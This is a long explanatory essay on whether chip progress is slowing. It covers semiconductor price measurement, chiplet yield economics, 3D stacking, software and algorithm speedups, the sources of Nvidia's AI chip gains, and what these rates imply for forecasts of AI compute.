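Economists' estimates of how fast finished chips are getting cheaper differ widely. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) found that quality-adjusted prices of Intel's desktop processors fell by 42 per cent a year between 2009 and 2013, while the official American index showed a fall of only 6 per cent a year. The index tracked the price of each model over time, which had worked well while Intel cut the prices of old models whenever better ones came out. By the end of the period Intel rarely cut the published prices of old models, so the index missed most of the improvement that came with new ones.

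Byrne and colleagues instead used a hedonic regression, which estimates how the price of a chip of constant quality changes. They measured quality by speed on standard test programs. Flamm used technical features such as clock rate, cache size and number of cores, and found that prices fell by only 3.5 per cent a year from late 2010 to 2014. He objected that speed alone leaves out features that affect the price. When he simulated a market where quality-adjusted prices fell by $10, a regression on speed alone estimated a fall of $75. Byrne and colleagues argued that a list of technical features misses improvements in processor design.

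A cruder calculation, without regression, suggests that Flamm's estimate is too low. The average list price of new Intel desktop chips fell by 11 per cent a year over 2000–2013, while performance rose by 17 to 29 per cent a year from the middle of that decade, depending on the test. Together, these figures imply that performance became 24 to 31 per cent cheaper each year. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* that official statisticians have since adopted hedonic adjustment for semiconductors.

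None of this refutes Or-Bach, because a better design lowers the price of performance even if every transistor costs the same, and both studies end before most of the disputed nodes.

DRAM, a computer's main memory, is a more direct test because it stores each bit with one transistor and one capacitor. Flamm reports that Korean export prices for DRAM fell by 38 per cent a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by 2 per cent a year until 2016. By then three companies made most of the world's DRAM, so weak competition may partly explain why prices stopped falling.

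### Why companies still buy new nodes

A new node can be worth buying even if the cost per transistor stays flat, because smaller transistors use less power and more of them fit on a die. This matters most to companies whose dies are already near the largest size that lithography machines can print. Or-Bach himself later cited such system-level benefits as the reason the industry keeps shrinking transistors.

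Companies that don't need the newest manufacturing nodes can wait. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm node for graphics processors and stayed at 28 nm for five years. The foundry GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7 nm node in 2018, saying that most of its customers had no plans to use it.

### Chiplets

Large dies are expensive partly because a single flaw can ruin them. If flaws land on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a die of area A has DA flaws on average, and the chance that it has none is

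Y = e^(−DA)

At a defect density of 0.1 per cm², an 800 mm² (8 cm²) die has a yield of e^(−0.8), or 45 per cent, while a 200 mm² die has a yield of 82 per cent. A company can therefore raise its yield by making four small dies, or chiplets, and joining them in one package.

The manufacturer has to test the chiplets before joining them, because the saving comes from throwing away a bad 200 mm² piece without losing three good ones with it. If four untested chiplets are joined, the chance that all of them work is 0.82 to the fourth power, which is 45 per cent again.

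At $30,000 a wafer, silicon costs about 42 cents per square millimetre. One working 800 mm² die then costs about $760, and four working chiplets cost $415. The chiplets also need circuits to communicate with one another. If those add 10 per cent to the area, the cost rises to $465, and if 5 per cent of the finished packages fail, to $490. The remaining $270 has to cover the extra testing and a more expensive package. (The 10 and 5 per cent are invented, but any real design has both losses.)

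Packaging can use up much of the savings from chiplets. One method places the chiplets on an interposer, a slab of silicon with wires in it, but Holt described its cost as "rather prohibitive" for wide use. Intel's alternative was to embed a small silicon bridge only where two dies meet. Tom's Hardware adds that chiplet designs tend to use more power, and that capacity for advanced packaging is as hard to get as capacity on the newest nodes.

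The yield formula also slightly overstates the benefit of chiplets, because companies often switch off the damaged part of a flawed large die and sell the chip as a cheaper model. Splitting a small chip saves little silicon, only 14 per cent for a 200 mm² die split into four.

Chiplets offer a second saving that may last longer. A designer can put logic on the newest node and leave SRAM and external connections, which hardly shrink, on an older, cheaper one. AMD's Ryzen desktop processors and Intel's Meteor Lake laptop processors combine dies made on different nodes.

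But better yield lowers the cost only once. In the example, the cost before testing and packaging fell by about a third, roughly the same as one year's drop when transistors were getting 30 per cent cheaper every year.

### Stacking dies and transistors

AMD's 3D V-Cache places a die of SRAM on top of a processor die. Hybrid bonding joins their metal contacts directly, without solder. The processor gets more cache without a larger footprint, but AMD still pays for both dies and for the bonding. Stacking finished dies therefore raises the number of transistors per square millimetre of package without making the transistors cheaper.

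Stacking can cut costs under the right conditions, as it has for flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives. Flamm describes how manufacturers stopped shrinking flash cells and began stacking them with existing technology because this was cheaper. They can etch holes through many identical layers at once, so an extra layer adds relatively little work. But a processor's layers are all different, so each needs its own patterning.

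Heat is the other difficulty. Two layers of busy logic give off about twice as much heat per square millimetre as one, and the lower layer's heat has to escape through the upper layer or the package below. Memory is easier to stack because most of its cells are idle at any moment.

Chipmakers can also stack transistors within a die. The stacked transistors on imec's roadmap are called complementary FETs, or CFETs, because one transistor in each pair conducts when its input is high and the other when it is low. In June 2026, IBM unveiled a prototype chip with what it calls a nanostack architecture, which doubles transistor density. By the cost formula, doubling the density makes transistors cheaper only if the wafer costs less than twice as much and the yield doesn't fall too far. The added steps raise the wafer's cost and lower the yield. If each of three layers has a yield of 90 per cent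 and a flaw in any of them ruins the die, the stack's yield is 73 per cent.

Building a second layer of transistors directly on a first is hard because making transistors normally takes temperatures around 1,000 °C, which would destroy the layer below. *New '3D' Computer Chips Could Extend Moore's Law, Study Shows* (Nield, 2026) reports that University of Illinois researchers got around this by doing the hot steps in advance on very thin, flexible sheets of silicon, then laying each sheet over the finished circuit at less than 200 °C. They built three layers, with working logic and a memory cell spread across all of them. Stacking this way could reduce the footprint of a six-transistor SRAM cell without shrinking its transistors.

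The Illinois circuits still need higher voltages than normal chips. Power rises with the square of the voltage, so 20 per cent more voltage produces 44 per cent more heat, which is especially hard to remove from a stack.

### Is it fair to count by the package?

Gelsinger's goal of a trillion transistors is for a whole package. Supporters of chiplets can quote Moore, who wrote in 1965 that it might prove more economical to build large systems out of smaller functions, "separately packaged and interconnected". This anticipates the reasoning behind chiplets, but it doesn't justify adding up their transistors, because Moore was describing functions in separate packages, each of which would have been a separate circuit in his graph.

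Moore's 1975 point about larger dies is a better argument for counting transistors per package. If adding silicon counted then, it is hard to exclude it now. But components were getting cheaper as dies grew. The count per package is a fair measure of Moore's law only if the cost per transistor, including packaging, also falls, because otherwise a company can raise the count simply by buying more silicon.

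3D InCites' *Trillion Transistors at IEDM* predicted that processor packages would pass a trillion transistors between 2028 and 2030. Nvidia's Blackwell package has 208 billion, on two large dies. Huang's factor of 1.6 gives about 330 billion for its 2026 successor, Rubin, or about a third of a trillion. Growth from Intel's 100 billion in 2022 to Rubin's 330 billion is a doubling every 2.3 years, which would bring packages to a trillion in about 2030.

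The total is much higher if memory counts. Rubin's package also contains 288 gigabytes of stacked DRAM, which adds more than 2 trillion transistors at one per bit. Cerebras, an American chip company, passed a trillion without chiplets. Its 2024 processor has 4 trillion transistors on a single piece of silicon almost as large as a wafer.

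## If shrinking slows, what else can make computers faster?

Better software, better algorithms and specialised chips can make some tasks tens or thousands of times faster. But each improvement helps only some programs, whereas smaller transistors help nearly all of them. Many of the gains also come only once. The peak speed of Nvidia's AI chips, for example, rose about a thousandfold in roughly a decade, and the company estimates that better manufacturing contributed a factor of only about 2.5. The total computing power available to AI has grown even faster, because companies also buy more chips every year.

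Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, made the best-known case for speeding up computers by means other than shrinking transistors. Their title reverses that of a 1959 lecture, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", in which the physicist Richard Feynman foresaw miniaturisation. They use "the Bottom" to mean semiconductor physics and manufacturing, and "the Top" to mean software, algorithms and hardware architecture (how designers organise a processor). They argue that gains from the Bottom are running out, so most future gains must come from the Top.

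*A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) shows how much speed gains in ordinary processors have slowed. On a standard set of programs, processor speed grew by 52 per cent a year in the best period, 23 per cent after Dennard scaling ended, and only about 3 per cent at the end of the paper's graph.

### Slow software

While processors were improving quickly, programmers could save time by writing less efficient code. MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* gives the example of a program that only needs to recognise a spoken "yes" or "no". A programmer might adapt one that recognises a wide range of words instead of writing a new one from scratch. If each such shortcut is 80 per cent as efficient as custom code, stacking twenty of them leaves 0.8²⁰, or 1.2 per cent, of the possible speed.

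To show how much speed simple code can waste, Leiserson and colleagues multiplied two 4096 × 4096 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The result has 16.8 million entries, and each takes 4,096 multiplications, so the job requires about 69 billion multiplications and nearly as many additions. They began with a few lines of Python and improved the program in steps. Hennessy and Patterson report the speed-ups below. Python Programming Learning Circle's *Beyond Moore's Law* gives the first and last running times, and the times in between are calculated from the speed-ups.

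| Version | Running time | Gain over previous version | Gain over Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | about 7 hours | | 1× |
| C | 9 minutes | 47× | 47× |
| With parallel loops | 70 seconds | 7.8× | 366× |
| With better use of memory | 3.8 seconds | 18× | 6,727× |
| With vector instructions | 0.41 seconds | 9.3× | 62,806× |

Python is slow here because a second program, the interpreter, has to read the code as it runs. At every multiplication, the interpreter checks what kind of values it has and looks up how to multiply them. A C compiler works out both before the program runs and translates the loops into the processor's own instructions.

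The C version still used only one of the machine's 18 cores. The rows of the result don't depend on one another, so the next version calculated many of them at the same time. It ran 7.8 times as fast as the C version, rather than 18 times, probably because the cores often had to wait for data.

The third change dealt with that delay. Every number in the two matrices takes part in 4,096 multiplications, but a matrix of this size fills at least 67 megabytes, too much for the processor's caches. Simple loops therefore fetch the same numbers from main memory repeatedly. The improved program cuts the matrices into small blocks and does as much work as possible on each block while that block is in the cache.

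Finally, vector instructions apply one operation to as many as 16 numbers at once, so the processor has fewer instructions to fetch and decode. All of these gains came on the same hardware. If speed doubled every two years, it would take 32 years to match their combined effect.

### How typical is the example?

Few people who care about speed would multiply large matrices with plain Python loops. As Hennessy and Patterson note, one would expect them to use a library, which is ready-made code that specialists have already tuned. In PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), a test on a laptop with smaller matrices, Python's usual numerical library was 2,992 times as fast as plain Python. C was 237 times as fast, compared with 47 in the paper, so the measured speedup also depends heavily on the baseline.

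Course slides by FastCode (2024) show that a hand-tuned program can be only slightly faster than a library. In a separate run of the 4096 × 4096 exercise, with different timings from the paper's, the hand-tuned program took 0.39 seconds and Intel's library took 0.41. The hand-tuned program reached 42 per cent of the processor's theoretical peak, so further tuning could make it at most 2.4 times as fast. Any speedup beyond that would require a better processor or a better algorithm.

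Many programs are also harder to divide among cores. Amdahl's law gives the limit:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)

where s is the share of the original running time that has to stay on one core, and n is the number of cores. If s is 1 per cent, 64 cores make the program 39 times as fast. If it is 10 per cent, they make it only 8.8 times as fast.

Leiserson told MIT CSAIL that most applications would not speed up as much as his example did, but Hennessy and Patterson think that many programs could become 100 to 1,000 times faster. This is plausible for code that nobody has tried to speed up. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, for instance, describes how rewriting a company's recommendation program in C cut its running time from about a second to less than 10 milliseconds. Such gains are much less plausible for databases or web browsers, whose developers have been tuning them for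 years.

Tuning also takes engineers' time, and MIT CSAIL warns that a company may not know what it will gain until it has spent the money. Google or Amazon can recover the cost from a small improvement because they run the same code on so many machines, but a small company often can't.

### Better algorithms

An algorithm is the procedure that a program follows, and a better one solves the same problem in fewer steps. Suppose an old algorithm needs n² steps to process n items and a new one needs n × log₂ n. The new algorithm needs a hundredth of the steps for a thousand items and one fifty-thousandth for a million. Better algorithms therefore help most on large problems.

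Leiserson and colleagues use the example of the maximum-flow problem, which is to find how much can pass through a network of pipes or roads with limited capacities. Since the late 1970s, better algorithms have sped up its solution nearly as much as better hardware has. But they may have picked an unusually good case, and Thompson later helped check a much larger sample.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each a set of solutions to one problem. Nearly half had barely improved, while 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year, mostly because newer algorithms avoided a number of steps that grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

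| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family has improved faster than hardware only on problems with about a trillion items. Progress comes in jumps. In 1971, researchers cut the work of building an optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly, from exponential to n³ steps and then to n log n. Nobody has found an exact method with a better growth rate since. Across all families, improvements have become rarer since the 1970s, in some cases because the best known algorithm is already as good as is mathematically possible.

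These figures count steps in the worst case, and some algorithms with fewer steps on paper are useless in practice. A famous 1990 method for multiplying matrices has no known implementation, because it is faster only on impractically large matrices. Sherry and Thompson found that such cases were exceptions among the algorithms they could check. Still, Shang-Hua Teng, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, wrote that a later breakthrough in maximum flow needed simplifying before anyone could use it in the real world. Mytton asks in *Paper notes* how many published algorithms ever reach the programs most developers write.

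The study probably also understates progress because it leaves out approximate methods, including most of machine learning. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* cites a 2020 OpenAI estimate that the computation needed to train a neural network to the level of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

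Language models have improved faster. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running one at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for some of this, but hardware prices have not dropped nearly fast enough to explain most of it.

### Specialised chips

A general-purpose processor uses most of its energy to determine which operations to perform, rather than to perform them. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Bill Dally (2023) gives the example of an ARM processor that uses 250 picojoules to carry out an instruction, while adding two 16-bit numbers takes only 0.032 picojoules. Dally is chief scientist at Nvidia, which sells more specialized chips with less of this overhead.

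Google designed its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in use since 2015, specifically to run neural networks, which consist mostly of matrix multiplications. The chip has a grid of 256 × 256 small multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, and control circuits occupy only 2 per cent of its area. It works with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the 32-bit or 64-bit numbers in most scientific programs but good enough for running many networks. According to Hennessy and Patterson, it ran Google's networks 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor, with more than 80 times the energy efficiency.

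Tao Schardl, one of Leiserson's co-authors, likewise told MIT CSAIL that specialised hardware can run applications "tens to hundreds of times faster". Only applications that suit the hardware get this speedup, so a TPU would do little for a word processor.

### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

Dally compared Nvidia's K20X chip of 2012 with its H100, released about ten years later. Peak speed rose from 3.94 trillion operations a second to 4,000 trillion. A later version of his slides, published by the National Academies, adds the B200, at 20,000 trillion.

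| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| More silicon | | 2× |
| All together | 1,000× | 4,800× |

The largest factor is the use of fewer bits per number, which fell from 32 on the K20X to 8 on the H100 and 4 on the B200. The work of multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits. In Dally's figures, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules, while an 8-bit one takes 0.2 and needs a circuit 12 times smaller.

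Chips use less energy per calculation when each instruction does more arithmetic. On Nvidia's chips, fetching and decoding an instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules, while a single multiplication and addition of 16-bit numbers takes 1.5. Nvidia therefore added instructions that multiply whole blocks of a matrix, which reduced the overhead from 20 times the energy used for arithmetic to about a fifth of it.

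Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. If a model's developers set two of every four weights (the numbers the model learned in training) to zero, the chip does only half the work. According to NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, this can be done without making the model less accurate.

Dally's factor of 2.5 for manufacturing may measure only how much faster or more efficient the same circuit became. It can't refer to density, because Nvidia moved from 28 nm to 5 nm over this period, and logic density probably rose at least sixfold between 28 nm and 7 nm alone. Denser transistors also gave Nvidia room for its large arrays of multipliers, so the table probably understates manufacturing's contribution, and Nvidia has a commercial reason to stress its designs.

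These are also peak speeds at different levels of precision. Without the factors for shorter numbers and sparsity, the thousandfold gain shrinks to 12.5 × 2.5, or about 31. This is roughly what doubling every two years would give over a decade, and it applies only to programs that consist mainly of matrix multiplication.

Much of the gain can't be repeated. Number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 4, so they can't shrink much further. Instruction overhead is now so small that removing it completely would save less than a fifth of the energy. From the H100 to the B200, shorter numbers contributed a factor of 2, doubling the silicon contributed another factor of 2 that buyers have to pay for, and manufacturing contributed a factor of only 1.2.

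Dally sees room for more. He reports that a test chip made on a 5 nm process performs 95.6 trillion operations a second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for the H100. The test chip used 4-bit numbers and a very low voltage, and it measures only 0.153 square millimetres, so a full product would fall far short of a tenfold improvement from this alone.

Better software can make a chip faster even after it goes on sale. On a standard set of training tests, Nvidia's A100 became up to 2.5 times as fast in two and a half years without any change to the hardware. Nvidia could do this because it controls the chip, its instructions and the main software libraries. Leiserson and colleagues had predicted that gains from software, algorithms and hardware architecture would be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and would come most easily where one organisation controls a large component. AI chips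 fit that prediction well, except that their gains have so far been steady.

### Better chips or more chips?

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It had grown roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant.

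A large part of this growth comes from the number of chips. An earlier Epoch study of the leading AI supercomputers also found that performance grew 2.5-fold a year, and Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* reports that the number of chips in them rose 1.6-fold a year. Performance per chip must then also have risen about 1.6-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.6), contributing about as much as the increase in the number of chips.

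The growth in computing power from Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 came more from extra chips than from better ones. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter, and their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip was only about 1.2 times as powerful.

Dally gave a similar account of the longer run in a talk summarised by *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). He said that demand for computing had grown by a factor of 10 million while GPUs had become 5,000 times faster. The remaining factor of 2,000 has to come from using more GPUs.

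A better chip can also cost more, so it doesn't necessarily deliver more performance per dollar. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every 9 months, while their purchase cost doubled every 13 months. At those rates, performance per dollar rose by a third each year, or doubled every 2.4 years. That is close to the two-year doubling of Moore's law, even though a logic transistor costs about as much at 2 nm as it did at 7 nm.

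Peak speed may understate what buyers get. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. How fast a chip runs an agent also depends on how quickly it moves data, which peak speed doesn't measure.

### What this means for forecasts of AI compute

A forecast that applies "Moore's law" to AI can be too high or too low, depending on the quantity it predicts. The table extends each recent rate for five years, purely to show how much the rates differ.

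| Quantity | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Logic density, at its 2018–2025 rate | 1.17× | 2.2× |
| Performance per dollar, AI supercomputers | 1.33× | 4× |
| Doubling every two years | 1.41× | 5.7× |
| Performance per AI chip | 1.6× | about 10× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× | 98× |
| Computation used to train the largest language models | 5× | 3,125× |

The last row is Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2020. A forecast of training compute based on the two-year rule would have been far too low, because developers spent more each year and used a growing share of the available chips for their largest models. But training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, its growth will eventually have to slow to about that rate, unless developers train for longer or use the chips more efficiently.

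Growth of 2.5-fold a year depends on budgets. If the cost of a leading supercomputer keeps doubling every 13 months, the successor to a $10 billion machine will cost about $245 billion in five years. Electricity is another constraint. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the power demand of the world's AI chips at more than 10 gigawatts in January, about twice what New York City uses.

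If spending stopped growing, the computing power bought each year would grow only as fast as performance per dollar. The two-year rule would then be a reasonable, slightly optimistic guess for the next few years. But it would depend on Nvidia, Google and their rivals finding new efficiency gains as large as the move from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers, rather than on cheaper transistors as before.
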